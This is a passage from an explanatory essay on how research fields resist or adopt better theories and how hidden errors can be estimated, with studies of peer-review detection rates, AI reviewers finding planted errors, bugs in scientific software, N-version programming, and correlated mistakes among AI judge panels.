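The model's least realistic assumption is that nobody changes their mind, which makes change extremely slow when evidence is weak. In a field of constant size, with α at 0.4, power at 0.5 and no bias, the Better theory takes about 12 tenured careers to grow from a tenth of the field to half. If a career lasts 30 years, that is more than three centuries. With power at 0.9, it takes about one career. A Better theory also declines slowly. With the bias of 0.2, its share takes about eight careers to fall from 10 percent to 5. So in practice the model describes a long stalemate more than a takeover,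 which leaves plenty of time for somebody to invent a better test.

Research fields often change their views in much less time than a career lasts, so scientists must be persuading one another. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported in 1984 that a bacterium might cause stomach ulcers. Many specialists scoffed, but patients given antibiotics stayed well, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended the treatment. Researchers have also tested the idea, usually credited to the physicist Max Planck, that new truths win only when their opponents die. According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), studies of major new theories have found little support for the claim that established scientists accept them more slowly than novices do.

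The model also allows only two theories, which is unusual. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how ulcer researchers in the 1940s weighed acid, stress, inherited weaknesses and an "ulcer personality". A 1950 theory attributed ulcers to the ratio of all the causes, added together, to the body's resistance. Researchers with such mixed views don't belong to either of the model's two camps.

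Having more camps can help a minority. Suppose a tenth of the field holds the Better theory, and the rest is split evenly between two wrong theories whose supporters are as biased against each other as they are against supporters of the Better theory. With the same numbers as before, a candidate from either wrong camp gets tenure with probability 0.49, and a Better candidate still has 0.536. The Better camp's share of the field therefore grows, at least at first, although it would have lost to a single united camp.

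Finally, evaluators aren't a random sample of their field. *The Paradox of Reform Resistance* (Rolfes, 2026) cites a finding that a quarter of American universities that grant doctorates trained 71 to 86 percent of tenure-track faculty, depending on the field. Rolfes acknowledges that these universities may simply train people better. Either way, the views held in a few departments have more influence than those departments' share of the field would suggest. If 30 percent of a field holds the Better theory but only 10 percent of its evaluators do, the theory loses ground, even though 30 percent is well above the tipping point.

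Uneven selection can also favor the better theory. If the minority has its own departments and each camp evaluates only its own candidates, a Better candidate gets tenure with probability 0.68 and a Worse one with probability 0.60, so the Better theory grows whatever its initial share. A few universities or funders where dissenters judge dissenters could therefore do much to help a better theory spread, though they would also protect dissenters who are wrong.

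### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues looked for direct evidence that leading scientists keep their fields from changing. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. For each scientist, they took the papers published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death and used an algorithm to find other articles on the same subject. The algorithm compared subject terms and the words in titles and abstracts but ignored citations and collaborations, so it could find articles by people who had no connection to the scientist. They treated each paper and its related articles as a subfield.

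This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The team compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were alive, matched on things like the star's age and the number of citations to the original paper. Before the deaths, the two groups had been publishing at similar and similarly changing rates. Afterwards they differed:

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to comparison subfields |
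|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of all papers | +38% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 8.6 percent rise is roughly 3 to 15 percent. The total number of papers barely changed, because within about five years the new arrivals had made up for the drop in the co-authors' output. The number of papers with few citations did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though many were experienced researchers elsewhere. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on newer ideas and mostly cited work from outside it.

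The stars themselves probably did little to block these people. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, which fits their finding that newcomers arrived mainly in the subfields of the most-cited stars. The stars' co-authors may have done more to keep outsiders out. Among the most-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent after the star's death where few or none of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, but did not measurably rise where more co-authors did. These subfields may have differed in other ways, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

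Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that evaluators' bias towards their own camp could explain what happens in a field after a star scientist dies. The study of these deaths only modestly supports this, since it didn't measure hiring or promotion and found little sign that the stars had direct control. It also doesn't show that the stars' ideas were false. The new papers seem to have added to the older work more than they overturned it, and a highly cited paper isn't necessarily correct. The newcomers' total output didn't increase, so they presumably dropped other projects, and nobody knows what those would have produced. The effect was concentrated among stars who died younger, which doesn't fit the popular picture of an old professor holding everyone back.

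The study does show that a prominent person can affect who works on a question without refusing anyone a grant or a job. An outsider who finds that everyone in a small specialty agrees should therefore ask who decided not to join it.

### When stubbornness helps

Some models of science support the opposite conclusion. Zollman (2007) imagined scientists choosing between two methods, such as two treatments for the same disease. One works slightly more often, but the scientists can learn how well a method works only by using it. In each round, they use the method they think is better, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

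If the better treatment happens to do poorly in its first trials and every scientist hears about it, they all switch to the other one, and nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When fewer scientists see each result, a few are likely to keep using the better treatment until its real success rate becomes clear. In one simulation, ten scientists chose between a treatment that worked 50 percent of the time and one that worked 50.1 percent of the time. They settled on the better one in 89 percent of runs when everyone saw all the results, and in 97 percent when each saw only their own and two neighbours'. However, Zollman found that the more reliable groups take longer to agree.

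He later gave the scientists stronger initial opinions. When these were strong enough, full communication became the best arrangement, because nobody gave up on a treatment after a few bad results. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly informed often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A field benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other things help groups solve problems in this way, including people's reluctance to change what they are doing.

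*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows, however, that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and two methods that are almost equally good. If one method is clearly better or the experiments are large, misleading runs of results are rare, and limiting communication mostly wastes time.

Zollman's historical example was research on ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American specialist, reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the ulcer bacterium well. On the usual account, his paper was so widely read that researchers abandoned the bacterial theory for decades. Radomski and colleagues checked this by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's paper. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible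 cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a variant of it.

The bacterial theory had already lost nearly all its support, at least in English-language research. Researchers had failed to repeat earlier experiments that blamed the wrong bacteria, and an operation that cut the nerve controlling stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical cases of harm from too much communication may be hard to find, so nobody knows how often such harm occurs outside simulations.

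### Which result applies

The scientists in Zollman's models are stubborn about their own research and cannot end a colleague's career, whereas those in Akerlof and Michaillat's models are stubborn when they evaluate other people's research. A researcher who persists with an unpopular theory keeps producing data about it, but an evaluator who denies that researcher tenure ends the supply of data.

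Zollman's result is most useful early, when two approaches look about equally good and the evidence on each comes only from the people who use it. Pressing such a field to agree quickly would be a mistake. The promotion model is a better guide once most evaluators belong to one side and either the tests are weak or careers don't depend on their results. Asking dissenters to be patient won't help much then, because they may leave no successors. They need evaluators from outside the majority, or a test strong enough that the majority can't ignore its result when deciding who gets jobs.

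An outsider can check whether anyone who worked on a rival theory got a permanent post in the specialty over the past ten or twenty years. If nobody did, agreement among the tenured members is weak evidence for their theory, since promotion committees may have filtered out the dissenters. The outsider can't tell from the appointments whether the dissenters were right, because the list would look the same whether their theory was better or worse.

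## Estimating how many errors have gone unnoticed

Reference lists, sample sizes and hiring records can give an outsider reasons to doubt a claim, but they don't show how many mistakes remain unnoticed. Software testers want that number before every release to decide whether a program is ready. Harvey Mudd College's course page *Testing and Bug Discovery* describes what they count instead, such as the share of planned tests that a program has passed. That share measures how much testing people have done, which is only loosely related to how many bugs remain. Two other methods estimate the number of remaining bugs directly, and both can be used on papers.

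### Two ways to count what nobody has seen

In a planted-error test, someone inserts known errors into a program or paper and counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose an editor plants 10 errors, and a reviewer reports 6 of them along with 12 genuine errors. The reviewer seems to catch about 60 percent of errors, so the 12 are probably about 60 percent of the genuine ones. That gives an estimate of 12 / 0.6 = 20 genuine errors, 8 of them still unnoticed. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the genuine ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the reviewer looks more thorough than she is, and the estimate is too low.

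The other method needs no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists, the first reviewer found 6 of the second's 15, or 40 percent. Her own 20 errors are then probably about 40 percent of the total, which makes 50. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors found by both

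or here 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 errors, so about 21 remain unseen. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

The formula does not require good reviewers. The consultant John D. Cook shows that if there are N errors and the reviewers independently find shares p and q of them, the formula gives (Np × Nq) / Npq, which equals N whatever p and q are. Cook also simulated a program with 100 bugs and testers who found 30 and 40 percent of them, and the estimate was off by about 16 on average. The estimate is less reliable when the reviewers' lists are short. In the example above, an overlap of 4 would have given a total of 75, and an overlap of 9 would have given 33.

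The more serious problem is that reviewers seldom miss errors independently. Some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone, so the reviewers' misses are correlated. Suppose a paper has 50 errors, 20 easy and 30 hard, and each reviewer finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones:

| | Easy errors (20) | Hard errors (30) | All errors (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
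| Found by each reviewer | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Found by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.3 | 13.1 |

The formula gives 19 × 19 / 13.1, or about 28 errors in total. The reviewers have found about 25 different errors, so they would conclude that 3 remain, when 25 actually do. Both lists contain the easy errors, and under the formula this overlap makes the review look more thorough than it was.

An error that neither reviewer could find doesn't affect the estimate. QA Hiccups' *dont count on it* (2014), a software tester's blog post, compares this to fishing a pool 3 metres deep with a net on a 1-metre pole. However often people fish, they learn only about the top third.

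Software engineers have compared the method's estimates with known numbers of defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tried several versions on real inspections and found that with fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were much too low and no version was accurate enough. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also expected underestimates. They reported that a correction based on past experience improved the results, but a specialty reviewing a paper for the first time has no such experience.

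The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks only the statistics and the other only the laboratory methods, their lists will barely overlap, even if few errors remain. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two people seldom make the same one. If the lists of 20 and 15 errors in the first example each included 5 false alarms, the corrected total would be 15 × 10 / 6 = 25, half the original figure. Someone therefore has to verify the lists before the total is calculated.

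Papers have one advantage over programs: two reviewers can read exactly the same text. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* points out that developers fix a bug once someone finds it, so a second tester can't find it again. If both reviewers check the whole paper and someone removes the false alarms, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### What referees catch

Medical journals have tested their own referees by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper,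 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent. The trial mainly tested whether training helps, and neither a face-to-face course nor a self-taught package made much difference.

If two referees each caught 30 percent of errors independently, together they would catch 51 percent, and three would catch 66 percent. Real referees probably do worse than that because they tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, the error they reported most often was biased randomization of patients to treatments. They were much less likely to notice errors about the context of the study.

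Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected to using the number of errors referees report to estimate how many they miss. She had unknowingly been a referee in a BMJ test in which, according to the journal's editor at the time, none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. Greenhalgh had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list, which the editors didn't request. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor to reject a paper, so low counts partly reflect referees who sensibly stopped early.

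Stopping early doesn't explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not recommend rejection, because they had no reason to stop. In the 2008 trial, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the biased randomization, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did.

The evidence does not show that peer reviewers catch natural errors more often than planted ones, though planted errors could be harder to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials.

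Referees also look harder for errors in results they don't welcome. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from an association of science editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and rated its methods section lower, though the methods were identical. So referees probably catch the smallest share of errors in the claims that people in their specialty most want to believe.

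These rates allow a rough estimate of a paper's errors from a referee's report. If referees catch about 30 percent of major errors, a report that lists three suggests the paper has about ten. The estimate is unreliable for a single report, because individual referees vary widely and the test papers were unusually bad.

### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

AI systems now do some of this work, and Litvak (2026) tested several of them in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. Litvak drew up a list of 62 types of error and planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The systems found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting something the reader needed, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

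The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Litvak tested them between March and June 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so the individual scores are probably out of date.

The pooled score shows that adding reviewers catches more errors, but only up to a point. Five of the systems came from different companies and caught 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, only about two errors would have escaped all five, since 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.70 is about 0.02. In fact, seven errors escaped all five and every other system.

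All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out p-hacking. No system flagged the deletion. A two-reviewer estimate based on these systems would leave out every error of this kind. Human referees may be better at noticing what is missing, but nobody gave them these papers, so Litvak's 71 percent and the BMJ reviewers' 30 percent aren't comparable.

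Litvak acknowledges that an AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, that nobody checked all 100 errors by hand, and that the test didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and the rest may point to real problems in the original papers or be nonsense. A separate test at the University of Chicago, which Litvak cites, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best configuration found 71.6 percent of the errors. Litvak's headline figure therefore seems less likely to be an accident of the ten papers tested.

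Litvak suggests using planted errors to estimate how many errors of each kind ordinary papers contain. If reviewers catch 10 percent of the planted errors of some type, then by this method there are about ten times as many real errors of that type as reviewers find. The method can't estimate the number of omissions that no system catches, because that would mean dividing by a catch rate of zero.

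### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for naturally occurring errors in a sample of 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. The AI model GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or a table that contradicts the text. It then made a second pass to remove false alarms and mark mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers.

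To turn flags into an estimate of mistakes, the team needed to know the checker's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are real mistakes. The team examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. Many false alarms came from misreading the file, such as when the software dropped a square root sign and the checker then flagged the formula. Recall is the share of real mistakes that the checker finds. The team planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them.

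Of 4.66 flags, about 3.9 should therefore be real, and if those are 60 percent of the mistakes, the total is

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

This estimate uses the same arithmetic as the example of the editor who planted ten errors, and it is rough. The team chose the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially serious flag, and precision may differ in the rest. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker. With only 90 planted errors, the true recall could easily be 50 or 70 percent, which would make the total 7.8 or 5.5.

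The planted errors were also probably easier to find than natural ones, which authors and referees had already missed. If so, recall is lower than 60 percent and the true total is higher. And no reader, human or machine, can find a bug in code that the paper doesn't include.

Most of the mistakes are minor. In one paper, for example, the text gives the number of steps in a calculation as 500, while a table gives it as 1,000. But in about 27 percent of the papers, the checker rated at least one of its flags potentially serious. Some of these flags pointed to serious mistakes, such as an invalid step in a proof that undermined three of the four main theoretical results in a paper on optimal control. People and the checker often marked different mistakes as serious. Of the confirmed mistakes in the 60 papers, people marked 86 as serious, the checker marked 76, and both marked only 62.

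The average number of flags in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Some of the increase could be due to longer files, because the conference began requiring appendices in the same file in 2024–25. But flags still increased when the team checked only the first ten pages of each paper. Bianchi and colleagues connect the rise with hurried authors and overloaded referees. Later papers may also fit more mathematics into ten pages, so the count alone doesn't show that researchers have become more careless.

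### Errors in scientific software

Much of the evidence in modern research passes through software that referees never see. The geophysicist Les Hatton had a rare chance to find out how much difference that makes, because the companies that supply oil firms with seismic-processing software keep their programs secret from one another and had therefore written the same published algorithms separately. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how he and a colleague gave nine of these packages the same data and a 46-page document fixing every step and setting.

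After the first step, which only read the data from tape and converted its format, the packages agreed to about six significant figures. By the end of processing, this had gradually fallen to about one. Geologists were relying on two or three significant figures to decide where to drill, and Hatton thought the differences were large enough to put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

Hatton had good grounds for blaming bugs. Running one package on different machines gave results that agreed to four figures, so the hardware wasn't the main cause. Some results were shifted by one or two time steps, a typical sign of a programmer counting from the wrong place. Whenever he reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, they found a fault, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. These companies tested their software more carefully than most. Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific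 Software?* (2021) reproduces an earlier account of the same experiment, which put the growth in disagreement at about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code.

The comparison could not show which package was right, if any was. If all nine answers differ, at least eight are wrong, but nine identical answers could also be wrong, since independently written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. The experiment is also more than 30 years old and covers one industry, so its error rates are weak evidence about software today. Its method is still good, because comparing packages exposes errors that people using only one package could not have seen.

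Brain-imaging researchers learned something similar. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of the brain. A common way to decide whether an area is active is to keep the cubes that pass a first threshold, then check whether enough of them are next to each other to rule out chance. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested how three popular software packages did this. They took scans of people who were resting and ran 3 million analyses on randomly chosen groups, looking for responses to tasks that had never happened or for differences between groups that had none. This was a planted-error test in which the correct result was known to be no activity, so any active area the software reported was false.

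The packages should have reported a false area in 5 percent of analyses. With a lenient first threshold of 0.01, the rate was much higher, up to 70 percent with some settings. With a stricter threshold of 0.001, the rates were much closer to 5 percent. The main cause was that the packages wrongly assumed that the similarity in noise between neighbouring parts of the brain fades quickly with distance. In real scans it extends further, so large false clusters are more common than the formulas predict.

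News reports emphasized a bug that had been in one package, AFNI, for 15 years. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, repeated the simulations and found that fixing the bug typically lowered the false positive rate by no more than 3 to 5 percentage points at the lenient threshold. They maintain AFNI, so they had a stake in that result, but *Cluster failure* also identifies the noise assumption as the main cause. They also objected that the 70 percent was a maximum, and that most rates at the lenient threshold were between 20 and 40 percent. That is a fair complaint about the headline, but 20 to 40 percent is still a serious failure for a test meant to have a false positive rate of 5 percent.

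The original paper had its own error, which was about scale. It implied that the problem affected some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole literature. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that he regretted the number, and he published a rough replacement:

40,000 papers × 0.80 with original data × 0.59 that corrected for multiple tests × 0.79 that used clusters × 0.24 with a lenient threshold ≈ 3,600

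The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) puts the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies, or just over 10 percent.

Even those studies aren't necessarily wrong. A strong effect would survive a better analysis, though a result that barely passed might not. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out that a 70 percent chance of at least one false area doesn't mean that 70 percent of reported areas are false, because a study can report many true areas alongside one false one. Nichols's calculation also turned up a larger problem, unrelated to faulty software. About 13,000 papers seemed to include no correction for running thousands of tests at once, which anybody could have learned from their methods sections.

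### Errors that nobody notices

Faulty programs often crash or print nonsense, while a false claim can survive decades of use, as the case for radical mastectomy did. Errors in scientific software fall between the two in how easily they are noticed. Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, notes that programmers fix the bugs that cause crashes or absurd output before they publish, so the remaining bugs mostly produce output that looks reasonable. The seismic packages Hatton studied were in daily commercial use, and the faults he traced had been in them for some time.

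Soergel estimates how often bugs spoil a published result. For a typical analysis in biology, he guesses that the software has 100,000 lines, that 20 percent of them run, and that there are 10 errors per 1,000 lines. He also guesses that an error has a 10 percent chance of changing the outcome, and that a wrong outcome has a 10 percent chance of looking plausible. Multiplying these gives two harmful errors per run. For a short, carefully tested program he gets 0.05, or about a 5 percent chance of a harmful error. If errors fall at random, an average of two leaves about a 14 percent chance of none, so a wrong answer in the typical analysis is about 86 percent likely, rather than effectively certain as Soergel describes it. But Soergel acknowledges that the inputs are guesses, and the gap between 5 and 86 percent mostly shows how little anyone knows about the last two probabilities.

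Errors can go unnoticed even in widely used tools. Biologists use a table of scores called BLOSUM62 to compare proteins, and Soergel reports that it took 15 years for anyone to notice that it contained errors. The paper that reported them, "BLOSUM62 miscalculations improve search performance", found that the table worked better with the errors. Its users therefore had no bad results to make them suspicious.

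### Do errors add up?

Research builds on earlier research, so one might expect mistakes to accumulate until long arguments are almost worthless. If a result depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For that probability to reach 95 percent, each claim would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to be right.

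This calculation requires the probability that each claim is false, which counts of mistakes don't provide. Papers that average 6.5 mistakes may have no false conclusions if the mistakes are minor, such as wrong cross-references, but a single mistake in a proof may invalidate most of a paper's results.

Many results also have more than one argument behind them. Suppose three lines of evidence would each be enough alone, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Three fairly weak lines of evidence like these support a conclusion much better than ten good claims that all have to be true.

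Errors that tend to occur together have opposite effects in the two cases. If ten necessary claims tend to be right or wrong together, the result is more likely to be right than the calculation suggests. If they are always right or wrong together, the result has the same 95 percent chance as any one of them. Separate lines of evidence, however, lose much of their value when they share a weakness. Suppose the three lines all rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and each still fails 30 percent of the time overall. The chance that all three fail is then about 11 percent, four times the earlier figure.

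Such shared weaknesses are common. Brain-imaging laboratories in different countries may have scanned different people, but those that used the same software package with the same lenient threshold relied on the same assumption about noise. The four papers that supported beta amyloid in muscle all came from one laboratory, so they were closer to one line of evidence than to four.

This affects what a reviewer with limited time should check. In the chain of ten claims, proving one of them raises the chance that the result is correct only from 60 to 63 percent. In the other example, confirming the shared assumption cuts the chance that all three lines fail from 11 percent to about 1 percent.

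## Choosing reviewers who are independent and competent

Once someone knows which part of a claim most needs checking, they have to find people to check it. Reviewers should be independent of the people who made the claim, but they also have to understand it, and most people who understand it belong to the specialty.

Software testers treat independence as a starting point. The second edition of *The Art of Software Testing* gives several reasons for Myers's rule that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. Few people can finish building a program and then immediately try to break it. Programmers may also worry about how a supervisor or client will react to errors. Even those without this worry tend to carry their own misunderstandings into their tests.

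Myers extended the rule against testing one's own programs to whole organisations. Managers judge a programming team mainly by whether it delivers on time and within budget, and finding errors threatens both. A laboratory with a grant to renew is in much the same position. Myers made an exception for debugging, which means correcting errors that somebody has already found, because the original programmer does that more efficiently.

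University of Auckland lecture slides on the rule, *Myers’ testing principles* (2015), note the drawback that an independent tester may not know what the customer wants. Similarly, an outside reviewer of research can refute a version of the claim that nobody in the specialty holds.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the engineers' professional body IEEE, divides independence into three parts. The definitions here come from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since issued a revised edition (IEEE, 2025).

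Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or test any tools they share. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the budget, so they can't stop an unwelcome check by moving the money elsewhere.

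For research, these become questions about who chooses the method, who decides what the review reports, and who pays. An ordinary journal referee does only moderately well on them:

| Independence | Question to ask | Ordinary journal referee |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Who chooses the method? | Partly independent. The referee took no part in the work, but usually learned the same methods as the authors and reads their analysis instead of doing another. |
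| Managerial | Who decides what to report? | Partly independent. The referee can criticise anything, but the editor decides what happens next, and at many journals readers never see the criticism. |
| Financial | Who pays? | Partly independent. The authors don't pay the referee, whose grants and promotion may still depend on the same specialty. |

A score of "partly" on all three matches what IEEE calls internal review, in which a company checks its own software, preferably using staff who didn't write it.

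Reviewers can also be independent in some ways but not others. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that examined Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s found that the Johnson Space Center's safety office did not report to the Shuttle program but got part of its funding from the program. NASA's current rule, in *SWE-141*, bars reviewers who belong to a company associated with the developer or have any actual or perceived conflict of interest. If a small specialty applied this rule literally, it might have no eligible reviewers who understood its work.

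However, the US Air Force told the committee that the further reviewers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The committee wanted reviewers who already knew the system or had the background to learn it quickly.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Even reviewers who are independent in all three ways may make the same mistakes. Engineers once assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

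Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. For each input, the program had to produce 241 results, based on conditions such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

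The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers used a different 200 for each, so that one set of tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure.

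The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. At least three failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they make is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others. Students named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, so the difficulty of those parts probably explains many of the shared faults.

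Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models and used three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 were expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

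Both sets of results also show how much voting helps. The figures for people, and those for independent failures, follow from the published counts:

| Average failures per million inputs | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority of three programs | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

So voting was on average much better than relying on one program, but it fell far short of the theoretical prediction. For the AI agents, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each, slightly more often than the average single program. Voting seems to have removed either all of the failures or almost none, depending on whether two of the three programs shared a fault.

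### The reply to the critics

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the 1986 experiment. They said it was a small classroom exercise with inadequate testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA study said to contradict theirs had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. A count of identical faults misses cases where different faults make two programs fail on the same input.

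The strongest part of the reply is a NASA study of 20 programs written using a method close to the one the critics preferred. The study also found that failures weren't independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had concluded only that the independence assumption failed for their problem. They accepted that all the university experiments, including their own, were limited, and that professionals might produce different results.

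The critics still had a reasonable point about testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* covered 20 programs, which may be the same ones, and found that fewer than 12 percent of 61 faults were shared to any degree. It also found that proper testing would easily have caught most of the shared faults. But a few shared faults can cause most of the joint failures, and testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

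Referees who learned the same methods may all miss the errors those methods make hard to see, even if they work at different universities. A reviewer who would use a different method is more likely to catch them, much as X-ray measurements exposed the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use AI models to judge which of two answers is better, and take agreement among several models as a sign that the judgment is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the agreement is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together, then

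effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, 100 judges with that correlation would be equivalent to 4.7, and no panel of any size would reach five. The formula measures how much independent information a panel provides, not how often its majority is right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

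Using models from different companies as reviewers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and found that they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

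Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90 to 91.5 percent. But a panel of only the three models from different companies reached 93.3 percent, so a panel can gain independence and still be less accurate than a smaller, more competent one. These judges were comparing answers, not reviewing research. But AI reviewers of papers also share blind spots, as seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors were missed by every system.

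### Outsiders who don't know enough

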